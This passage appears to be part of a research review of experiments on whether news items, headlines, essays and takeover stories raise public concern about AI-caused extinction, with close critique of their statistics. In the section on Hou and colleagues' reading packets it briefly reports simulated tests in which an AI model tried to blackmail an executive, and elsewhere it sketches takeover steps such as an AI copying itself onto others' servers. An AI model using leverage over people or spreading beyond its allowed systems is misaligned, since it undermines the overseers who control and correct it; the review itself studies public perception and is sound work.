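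Her other measure has a further weakness. She asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted their awareness as increased if AI newly appeared on the list or moved up it. On average, 40% of participants met that standard, ranging from 26% to 64% across the surveys. But hardly anyone had mentioned AI beforehand, and someone who had never thought of it would naturally list it after ten minutes on the subject, though they might still think it very unlikely to cause extinction.

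Georgiadis found that videos raised estimates more than articles did, by an average of 4.8 points, a statistically significant difference. The format may not explain this difference, because her videos and articles covered different topics and featured different people. Two of the articles came from the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and the headline of one called for a more ambitious digital agenda in The Hague, given the dangers. Material like that would probably raise estimates less than material featuring Hawking, even in the same format. A fair test would give some people a video and others its transcript.

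### Seven more items

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven more news items and 350 Americans, 50 for each item. It also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The changes below are approximate averages.

| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Time (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | 11 | 1.3 |
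| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | 4 | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky's Time essay raised P(doom) estimates most, and the other Time essay tied for last of the seven items. The gap between them was 7 points, which could be mostly chance. If P(doom) answers have an SD of 25 points and people's before and after answers have a correlation of 0.8, the best and worst of seven equally persuasive items would typically differ by about 6 points.

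The Fox News video raised perceived likelihood about twice as much as the Fox News article but raised concern slightly less. This is the follow-up's only comparison of a video and an article from the same outlet, and with 50 people in each group, neither difference is reliable.

The Observatory concluded that reputable sources persuade more. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time had some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. Trust is a plausible explanation, but the items also differed in content, and several of the more persuasive ones featured professors or well-known people. Showing the same article under two different mastheads would test whether the outlet itself makes a difference.

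The Observatory also plotted length against effect, combining the April items with the earlier ones. Longer articles tended to lead more people to list AI as an extinction threat, while for videos the tendency was slight. There were exceptions, such as a Washington Post article that did far worse than a Salon article of about the same length. With so few items, the apparent effect of length could easily be due to the outlet, the author or the strength of the warning. Alexander's experiment did randomly assign people to a longer or shorter essay, and it found no significant advantage for the longer ones.

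Between the two rounds, the share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any item rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, an increase of 78% (the Observatory wrote 178%). Some of the increase may come from changing the sample from Americans and Dutch people to Americans only. The Observatory attributes it to the news coverage that followed ChatGPT's release. At least 80% of the April participants had heard of ChatGPT.

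Neither round measured whether the effects lasted. The Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, a little less than Alexander's two-thirds.

Some pilots rely on people's own reports of whether their views changed, instead of comparing their answers before and after. *Effective AI Outreach* describes one in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% said afterwards that their concern had increased. In AI Impacts' poll, which made the before-and-after comparison, only 20% raised their estimate. The two studies used different materials and measured different outcomes, but people who have just read a warning may also find it natural to say that it affected them.

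### Tests of recent takeover stories

The essays and news items in these studies were mostly arguments and warnings, with a few lines of scenario at most. *AI 2027* is a much better example of a takeover scenario, but there appears to be no published randomised test of it. The same may be true of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the film *The AI Doc*, but this is less certain. The before-and-after surveys at the Harvard event about the book had no control group. Field's small study of AI experts is still the closest to a direct comparison of an argument with a scenario.

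One experiment varied the date of AI's arrival, which is among the most conspicuous details in *AI 2027*. Menon and Zhang told some Americans that human-level AI was imminent and gave others a distant date. According to UC Merced, the people given the imminent date were not significantly more alarmed, and policy preferences hardly changed. The study was about automation and jobs, so it provides little evidence about fear of a takeover, but it casts doubt on whether adding a near date would be enough to make an argument more persuasive.

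A long scenario is also harder to test than a paragraph, because many people won't finish it. Even among Alexander's volunteers, who had chosen to read about AI risk on a blog they liked, 30% did not finish. Comparing only the people who finished the scenario with those who finished the argument would undo the random assignment, because people who finish a long story about AI takeover may be the ones who already found it believable.

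The usual solution is to compare everyone assigned to each text, whether or not they read it, but this dilutes the effect. Suppose 40% of people finish a scenario, and it raises their concern by 0.3 SD more than an argument would but has no extra effect on everyone else. The average advantage is then only 0.12 SD. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,090 people per group, compared with about 175 if everyone read to the end. Researchers could pay people to finish, but paid readers may respond differently from people who picked up the story out of curiosity. A short excerpt would be easier to finish, but it would leave out much of the chain of events that makes the story a takeover scenario.

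## Do news items about AI catastrophe raise its perceived likelihood?

Many more people see headlines about AI ending humanity than finish a long takeover scenario. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi tested the effects of such headlines. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran three studies between February and June 2024, with nobody taking part twice. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

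Each study had four groups. Three of them saw five headlines with their opening lines: one group saw headlines about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate harms (such as biased decisions and misinformation) and one about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines.

Five headlines and their opening lines can include a warning that AI might escape human control, and perhaps the name of an expert who expects it, but they are too short to explain how a capable system would defeat its makers. These studies therefore tested warnings of catastrophe, which are closer to the one-sentence statement of 2023 than to *AI 2027*.

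### Could it happen, and will it?

Hoes and Gilardi separate three judgements about a harm from AI. Capability is whether AI could cause the harm, likelihood is whether it will happen within the next ten years, and impact is how significant it would be. Someone who reads that AI could wipe out humanity might believe it but expect people to prevent it, or expect it to take 30 years.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. The results on the two scales are more consistent than they seem, because a rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale corresponds to about 0.56 on the ten-point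 scale, which is within the margin of error around the 0.31 (roughly zero to 0.6).

If answers on the five-point scale have an SD of 1.2 points, which is a guess, the headlines, which take a minute or two to read, moved people by a little over 0.2 SD. Alexander's essays appeared to raise concern by about the same amount before subtracting the change in his control group.

It is less clear that the headlines made catastrophe seem more likely. In the capability question, people rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so some may have been rating what AI could do rather than what it will do. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might be mixing likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about each. But the article's main text gives the existential headlines' effect on perceived likelihood only for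 immediate harms, not for existential outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anybody could calculate the missing figure.

The abstract describes the result as an increase in "concerns for catastrophic risks", but the main text bases that conclusion on the ambiguous capability question. The result is good evidence that a few headlines can make people take the possibility of catastrophe more seriously, but it does not show that they came to think catastrophe was more likely.

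People in the third study thought AI was less capable of causing existential harms than immediate ones and rated the existential harms less likely, but they rated the impact of both about equally. This is odd if they were picturing extinction, which most people would presumably consider worse than a biased hiring decision. Perhaps they gave a high score to anything that sounded bad, since the scale stopped at ten.

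In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes, but none of the three questions asked how worried they were. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* similarly objects that people had shown only that they thought existential risks less likely.

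### Why the number of hypotheses matters

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few results could easily look significant by chance, and they adjusted their p-values to account for this. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect.

The ten-point capability result had a p-value of 0.04, which rose to 0.25 after adjustment for multiple testing. The adjusted figures appear to come from applying a standard method, Benjamini–Hochberg, to each study separately. The third study had 24 hypotheses, so chance alone would produce about one p-value of 0.04 or lower (24 × 0.04 = 0.96). If four results were at least that strong, roughly one in four of them could be due to chance, which gives 0.25. The two five-point results remained significant after adjustment, with p-values of 0.01 or less.

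Correction makes every effect harder to establish. It therefore protects against reporting effects that don't exist, but not against wrongly reporting that there is no effect, which is the kind of claim Hoes and Gilardi were mainly interested in.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who share this view argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, to the benefit of technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. If it is right, seeing headlines about extinction should make people take immediate harms less seriously.

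The table shows how the existential headlines changed judgements of immediate harms.

| Judgement of immediate harms | Study | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
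| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what distraction would produce, though only the first is significant after correction. The exception is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second study. On its own, it would have counted as clear evidence of distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after correction.

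The third study is the better reason to doubt that fall. It found a small rise instead, and its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The same is true of its result for likelihood. But the second and third studies disagree about impact by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the second study's sample was British, and its participants each rated one randomly chosen statement about each type of risk, while those in the third study rated all of the statements. These differences may or may not explain the disagreement.

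According to the LessWrong post, the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. But the post's reasoning is sensible: learning about a new danger of something does not usually make its other dangers seem smaller.

Ratings may also be a poor measure of distraction, because a person can rate every harm nine out of ten, while newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have fixed budgets. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the harms, which forces a choice, but their main text covers only the ratings.

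The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the LessWrong post, once made the distraction argument himself and now says he was wrong. He distinguishes individuals' opinions, which these experiments measured, from advocacy groups' efforts to influence policy. He doesn't think distraction has happened in advocacy either, because AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to cooperate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, leaves it more open whether distraction affects institutions, including who gets funding and what regulators attend to, and an experiment with headlines can't settle that.

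Two readers of the LessWrong post raised further doubts. One suspected that the result holds for people with a superficial interest in AI but not for committed members of each camp, who do dismiss the other's worries. The other pointed out that the converse might be false, and that headlines about bias or job losses could reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group who saw such headlines, so their data could answer this too. The answer would help campaigners decide whether to mention both kinds of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues are interested in a different question, which is which kind persuades better.

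### What happens when people read several pages

Hou and colleagues gave people much more to read. Their "Doomsday" packet on catastrophic risks had seven to eight pages of excerpts from three sources: a Center for AI Safety paper on how AI could cause a catastrophe, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulated tests in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive by threatening to reveal his affair. The results include only participants who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

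The packet explained to some extent how an AI might seek power. The correct answer to one comprehension question on this was hacking systems, gaining resources, influencing politics and controlling infrastructure. These are the parts of a takeover scenario, but the packet did not connect them into a story.

Among the people who read this packet, agreement with statements about humans losing control of AI fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07. This may not mean the packet failed to persuade them, because the statements they judged after reading were harder to agree with. Before reading, they judged whether AI can influence opinions and decisions, which hardly anybody would dispute. Afterwards, they judged whether humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off.

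Hou and colleagues randomly assigned people to the packets and asked everyone the same questions, so these readers can be compared with the other participants. The other four packets contained neutral articles about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films or products). The table combines the two versions of each and shows the average change on each five-point scale.

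| Outcome | "Doomsday" packet | Language model packets | Recommendation system packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |

Agreement that humans may lose control of AI fell in every group, but it fell least in the "Doomsday" group, which had read about catastrophe. That group ended up agreeing about 0.2 to 0.6 points more strongly than readers of the neutral packets. Hou and colleagues did not report this difference because they tested only the change within the "Doomsday" group.

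The size of the difference depends heavily on which neutral packet the catastrophe packet is compared with. The language model packets are closer in subject, but they included an article about how nobody fully understands these models, which described understanding them as a step towards controlling future ones. Their readers had therefore just read a reason to agree with one of the later statements, that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. This probably made the effect of the catastrophe packet look smaller.

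The exclusions could also have distorted the comparison by making the groups less alike. Of the people given the catastrophe packet, 3 of 100 were excluded, compared with 63 of 400 for the language model packets, mostly or entirely because they failed the reading test. The statements people agreed or disagreed with were also about what "may" happen, and a person can accept such a statement while putting the chance at 1%. Even so, this is some evidence that a few pages about catastrophe, with a brief explanation of how it could happen, make a loss of control seem more plausible.

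### Vividness without an argument

Hou and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as if it were a person. They wrote two versions of each neutral packet. For example, one group might read about how models "think and make the decisions they do" and another about "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

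This is relevant to takeover scenarios because they almost always treat the AI as a character with plans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that anthropomorphic language may make speculative machine minds vivid to people, but notes that its causal role needs more research. Hou and colleagues' result suggests that the language has little effect when the subject is how chatbots work or how Netflix picks films. It might have more effect in a story where the AI wants something that humans don't.

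In an earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, frightening pictures had no detectable effect on opinion either. Participants read a sentence about AI's dangers, including the possible end of humanity, a sentence about its promise, or neither. Some also saw images of menacing AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read about the dangers, 59% among those who read about the promise and 58% among those who read neither. However, the researchers measured support for AI, and the images may have alarmed people without convincing them that development should stop.

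A short article about something real had a clearer effect on perceived threat. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* describes an experiment run soon after the launch of Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents talk to each other. The researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read about either AI-only social networks or uses of AI centred on people. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat and were more anxious about it in general.

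The comparison article may have been reassuring, so some of the difference may have come from its readers feeling better about AI rather than the other group feeling worse. The experiment was also small, with about 85 people per group. A difference had to be at least 0.3 SD to reach significance, so the estimate is likely to be too high if the true effect is modest. The effect came largely from heavy users of AI, but dividing 170 people by both article and usage leaves groups of around 40, which is too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.6 SD.

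The result is still relevant to anyone who wants to make AI takeover seem more concrete. Readers of the article learned that AI agents were already communicating with little human oversight, and afterwards they found the idea of AI as a threat to humanity more credible. A follow-up study could give all participants the same article and give half of them an additional account of how such agents might go on to take control.

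## Do stories persuade better than facts, and why?

The study led by Tabi Ward comes closest to testing whether stories about AI persuade better than facts. It used stories about four kinds of AI harm, each in two versions. One version followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to keep features such as length and tone consistent. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, 1,794 people rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

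According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, all the stories raised concern. Everyone read a story, so the difference between the victim and statistical versions is better evidence than the overall rise. Victim stories raised concern by 0.06 points more than statistical ones (p = 0.016). Ward's team reported this as b = −0.06 because they coded victim stories as 1 and statistical stories as 2.

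The 0.06-point gap in Ward's study can be converted to standard deviations (SD) using its p-value, which shows how large the gap was relative to the spread of answers. A p-value of 0.016 corresponds to a difference of 2.41 standard errors. With 1,794 people in two equal groups, the standard error is about 0.047 SD, so the gap was about 0.11 SD, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's first answers. Without that adjustment, the formula for detectable differences gives 0.13 SD for a study of this size, so finding the effect may have taken a little luck.

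### Was vividness responsible?

Ward's team used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is due to an intermediate variable. About 0.04 of the 0.06-point gap was due to how vivid readers found the story, and almost none was due to how controllable the risk seemed. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant, so the team concluded that vividness fully explained the advantage of victim stories.

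That conclusion is too strong. The margin of error around the remaining 0.02 runs from about −0.04 to 0.08, which includes the entire 0.06-point gap. Also, Ward's team could assign people to a story but could not control how vivid they found it, so readers might have called a story vivid because it had frightened them.

One caption in the write-up contradicts all this by describing victim stories as less vivid than statistical ones, but it is almost certainly a mistake. The estimated path through vividness is negative when statistical stories have the higher code, which fits the team's explanation that statistical stories were less vivid and therefore less worrying. The versions are numbered 0 and 1 in the caption instead of 1 and 2, but victim stories have the lower number either way, so this doesn't reverse the result. The caption could be correct only if vividness made people less concerned,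 in which case the write-up's advice to be vivid would make no sense.

None of the stories was about takeover, but one came somewhat closer than the rest. It followed a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and the write-up calls it the most compelling story. It was also the only one set in an imagined future, while the others came from news reports. This is mildly encouraging for takeover scenarios, which have to invent their victims. But people already understand the danger of nerve agents, and this was probably the deadliest of the four harms, so readers may have responded more to the severity of the harm than to the victim.

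The write-up also advises advocates to choose analogies that are easy to imagine. It contrasts asking an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cellular level with the point that AIs able to do human work could earn money and rent hardware until there were billions of them. The second example is easier to picture and describes a step toward takeover, but it has no victim, and Ward's team tested neither example. The advice assumes that a vivid description of a mechanism persuades in the same way as a vivid description of a person.

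### How a story might get past a reader's objections

Psychologists also have a theory of why stories persuade that doesn't require a victim. Green and Brock proposed in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000) that people absorbed in a story tend to adopt beliefs that fit it. They called this absorption "transportation", after the idea that a reader travels to the world of the story and comes back slightly changed.

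A reader who is following a story closely stops noticing the room around her, pictures the people and places, and responds emotionally to what happens to them. Facts that contradict the story then come to mind less easily. Green and Brock drew on earlier work suggesting that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader is reluctant to stop and make that effort, so she raises fewer objections. The events may also feel a little like her own experience, and if she likes a character, she may give more weight to what that character believes.

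Someone reading an argument compares each claim with what they already know, which gives them many opportunities to disagree. If the argument claims that an AI copied itself onto other companies' servers, they may wonder how it got past those companies' security. Someone who reads the same claim in a story may be more interested in whether anyone will notice in time.

To test the theory, Green and Brock gave 97 undergraduates a nine-page true story, "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Participants rated their absorption on a 15-item scale and answered questions about the world, such as how often stabbings happen in shopping malls and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Readers who were more absorbed thought violence was more common than less absorbed readers did, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD across three experiments. The difference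 in their views on psychiatric patients was less consistent, at 0.1 to 0.4 SD.

Since everybody read the same story, people who already feared violence might have found it more gripping. Green and Brock checked this by asking 50 other students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read it, and found that those beliefs did not significantly predict absorption. A later experiment with 258 people provides better evidence. The researchers used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs moved less towards the story. But the instructions may also have kept people from taking in what the story was about, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

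The evidence that absorption suppresses objections is less direct. Green and Brock asked readers to list their thoughts so they could count those for and against the story's implications. But people wrote things like "Horrifying", which fit neither category. In another experiment, more absorbed readers did find fewer false notes in the story.

These experiments are evidence that a gripping story changes beliefs more than a dull one. None of them compared a story with an argument, so an advocate might still do better by writing an essay.

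### Stories against the same facts

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, mostly find that stories persuade people more than no message does. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it, across 37 studies. A correlation r can be converted into SDs with the formula

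d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

if the groups are of equal size. That makes the effect on beliefs about 0.35 SD. *AI 2027* is a written story about an unfamiliar danger, however, and results for written stories are weaker in at least one field. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which combined 25 studies, reports a correlation of only 0.063, or about 0.13 SD. Audio and video stories had significant effects on attitudes, intentions and behavior, but printed ones did not.

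*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons of films, television and radio. It is more useful here because it separated two questions: whether a story persuades better than no message or an unrelated one, and whether it persuades better than the same information without a story. The table shows the estimates in SDs, with 95% confidence intervals for the comparison with facts.

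| Outcome | Story against no message or an unrelated one | Story against the same information without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behavior | 0.21 | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |

Only 14 comparisons tested stories against facts, so these estimates are very uncertain. In the bottom row, stories beat both no message and facts by about the same amount. Taken literally, that would mean plain information does almost nothing, which is hard to believe. The two columns come from different experiments, and the large but imprecise estimate for attitudes probably explains much of this odd result.

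P(doom) is closest to what Rahmani and colleagues call a belief, and for beliefs the best estimate of a story's advantage over the same information without a story is almost exactly zero. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change intentions. Its explanation is that beliefs depend mainly on thinking and intentions more on feeling. A takeover scenario might therefore make people want to act without making them think takeover is more likely.

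Rahmani and colleagues suggest that a different advantage of stories may be that more people choose to watch or read them. In several of the experiments they reviewed, people enjoyed the story more than the plain information. Experiments usually miss this benefit because everyone has to watch or read the message. But requiring this may also exaggerate how well stories work in ordinary life, since the average effect was 0.32 SD in laboratories and 0.11 SD in field experiments. The average effect was 0.27 SD immediately afterwards and 0.20 SD after a delay, so the effects seem to last, but those figures come from different studies, and almost every study that measured both found some decline.

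### Letters from 2050

The climate experiment in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* compared a story about a possible future with a factual report on the same future, a comparison AI researchers have not made. The researchers also asked people how likely that future was. They randomly assigned American parents to read a neutral report, a letter from an imaginary person living in 2050, or a letter from their own child in 2050. For the child's letter, parents supplied the child's name and age and chose an avatar, and an AI wrote the text. Every version described one future in which society acts on climate change and another in which it does not.

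Both letters increased parents' empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. Neither increased support for a package of climate policies. The estimated changes were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale, with margins of error that rule out a rise of more than about 0.2 points. Donations to a tree-planting charity didn't change significantly either. The letter from the parent's own child had no detectable advantage over the stranger's.

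The letters made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's, but did not make the bad future seem significantly more likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming. *AI 2027* also has a bad ending and a better one. If it affects readers the same way, it might make a successful slowdown seem less likely without raising their P(doom).

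The experiment may be only weak evidence against vividness, because parents who read a letter did not report picturing the future more vividly than parents who read the report. The letters were emotional, but perhaps not very concrete.

The researchers also analyzed only the 1,654 parents who read about both futures, out of 2,422 who passed the initial checks. If the three groups started out equal in size, about 82% of those given the report remained, compared with 64% of those given the stranger's letter and 59% of those given the child's. These uneven losses weaken the comparison and count against the idea that people are always more willing to finish a story than a report.

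A smaller experiment on local civic issues, with about 200 people, had a similar result. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), readers trusted stories built around scenes from people's lives more than stories built around people's opinions, but the scene-based stories did not directly change readers' positions.

### Stories about the reader's own life

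Some stories have changed opinions much more. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. It asks about their circumstances, writes an opening that fits them, and suggests a few words whenever they pause. Participants spent six or seven minutes writing.

One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. One group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the other experiment, with 894 people, this group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. In both experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned the remaining participants either to read a fixed story on the same subject or to use the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how far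 the personal stories moved people compared with each of these groups, in SDs.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against a fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against a fixed story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

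The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes about satellites far more than attitudes about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew less about the subject. But the experiments used different attitude questions, and the researchers did not vary how firm people's opinions were.

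A takeover scenario is normally a fixed story, so the results for fixed stories are relevant here. Subtracting the rows gives a rough estimate of their effect compared with irrelevant writing. They made the risks feel closer by 0.44 and 0.52 SD, but changed attitudes by only −0.06 SD on science funding and 0.13 SD on satellites. Both attitude changes are small enough to be chance. Most of the personal version's effect on satellite policy came from something that version added.

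It is not clear which feature of the personal stories accounted for their effect. Participants using the system supplied details about themselves, wrote their own text and read a different plot from the fixed story, and the experiments did not test these differences separately. The science funding comparison is especially loose, because the fixed story was about a girl cured by a new cancer treatment, while the personal stories were about delayed care.

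Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to find out whether closeness or absorption (transportation) explained the change in attitudes. Combining both experiments, they estimated that closeness and absorption together accounted for 59% of the personal stories' advantage over the fixed ones. In their estimate, about three-quarters of that came from closeness alone, and the rest came from closeness affecting absorption, which then affected attitudes. Absorption contributed nothing by itself.

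The test was not quite fair to Green and Brock's theory, so this result is weaker evidence against it than it appears. Both groups had a story to become absorbed in, so transportation could still explain why a story would persuade better than an argument. The measures of transportation and closeness also overlap. One transportation question was about picturing oneself in the scenario, and one closeness question was about imagining the effects on one's own life. And as in Ward's study, closeness was not randomly assigned. People who already cared about satellites may have both felt closer to the risk and supported more spending.

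Stories may also persuade by teaching readers facts. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the participants who said what had worked mentioned learning from the story how much they relied on satellites, often for card payments. A takeover scenario could similarly show readers which of the systems they use every day an AI might control.

The comments also suggest that making a story personal can backfire. Some people focused so much on their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Others complained that the satellite story described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or what could have prevented it. An advocate who adds a sympathetic family to a takeover scenario might likewise leave out the explanation that sceptics asked for.

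### Does video help?

Georgiadis found that videos raised people's estimates of extinction more than articles did, but her videos and articles had different content. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a better-controlled test from international relations, presented a foreign policy scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text or a short summary.

The video's effects on emotions and policy preferences were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and slightly weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to work best. All three longer versions beat the short summary on every measure except attentiveness.

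This suggests that an advocate with a limited budget should spend it on a fuller account before paying for a film. The result may not apply to a professionally made film, which could hold people's attention better than AI-generated footage. It also seems to conflict with the finding that, in health messages, audio and video stories worked but printed ones did not. Not all of those studies compared the same story in different media, so differences in content could explain some of the disagreement.

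### No past victims and an unfamiliar cause

The lack of real victims may weaken takeover scenarios less than one might expect. Green and Brock told some readers that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report and others that it was fiction, and the label made almost no difference to their absorption or beliefs. The nerve agent story in Ward's study also had an invented victim. A story doesn't need to focus on one person either. Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett (2020) found in *There's More to the Story* that stories about individuals and stories about whole groups could both increase support for community-level action.

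An unfamiliar cause is a bigger obstacle, and hardly anyone has experience of an AI acquiring power. Readers of "Murder at the Mall" already knew that people commit murders and had been to a mall, so they could accept the events as possible even if the murder was fictional. Green's later study of 152 undergraduates, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, found that people were more absorbed in a story about a gay man's fraternity reunion if it seemed realistic to them or they had relevant knowledge or experience.

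Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, give a reason why this could matter. Newer work suggests that absorbed readers keep connecting a story with their own lives, whereas researchers once thought they left the real world behind. A story has a stronger effect when it brings back memories that agree with it. Readers whose experience contradicts the story may start criticizing it and stop being absorbed. For example, a takeover scenario would fit the memories of someone who has watched an AI agent complete a day's work unsupervised, but conflict with those of someone who mainly knows AI as a chatbot that miscounts a guest list.

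Stories can also work better than facts when a subject is unfamiliar. *Narrative visualizations* describes experiments that showed people data on how COVID-19 spreads, which they knew little about. Accurate data on an unfamiliar subject can be so surprising that people distrust it, and an ordinary chart reduced their concern. Presenting the data as a narrative counteracted this drop. The argument for AI takeover has a similarly surprising conclusion, and people might be less likely to disbelieve it if a story reached it gradually. However, the COVID-19 narrative explained a process that was happening at the time and that readers could check against the news.

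Characters that people care about also help absorb them in a story, but takeover scenarios often lack such characters. Green and Appel describe stories as having characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that link those events. *AI 2027* has plenty of dates and causes, but its main actors are a company, two governments and a series of AI models. A character can be an animal or a machine, so the models may qualify, but it is unclear whether readers become attached to them. Hou and colleagues concluded from their experiment that people may respond more to a text's substance than to humanlike descriptions of AI.

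On this evidence, turning an argument about takeover into a story with the same content would probably raise concern by roughly 0.1 SD, and might not raise P(doom) at all. That estimate comes from studies of familiar AI harms, health campaigns and climate change, so the true effect could easily be zero or several times larger. It also leaves out any benefit from the extra content that a scenario usually contains. None of these experiments compared an argument that skipped a causal step with a version that explained that step.

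That omission matters because sceptics who ask how an AI would take over want to examine the steps, and transportation is supposed to persuade people by making them less inclined to examine them. A casual reader might become absorbed in *AI 2027* and come away more worried, partly because detailed scenarios tend to seem likelier than they are. A sceptic who stops at each step to ask whether it is possible will read the same text as an argument, so whether it persuades him will depend mostly on how good its explanations are.

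## Do far-fetched scenarios backfire?

Some advocates fear that a detailed takeover scenario will make readers less worried. A commenter on the LessWrong write-up of Ward's study said that takeover stories seem to backfire when they are too specific, although they probably have to be specific. The commenter gave no data, and no published experiment appears to test the claim.

People use "backfire" loosely, to cover both a failure to persuade and backlash, which is movement in the direction opposite to the message's aim. Suppose a woman with a P(doom) of 20% reads *AI 2027* and doesn't believe it. If her P(doom) is still 20% afterwards, the story has failed to persuade her but has done no harm. It has caused backlash only if it lowered her estimate.

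A takeover could also happen in other ways, so ruling out this route should barely lower her P(doom). If she had attributed one of her 20 percentage points to it, she would end up at about 19%. A poll in which most readers call a scenario far-fetched is therefore weak evidence of backlash.

### Some people move down after any message

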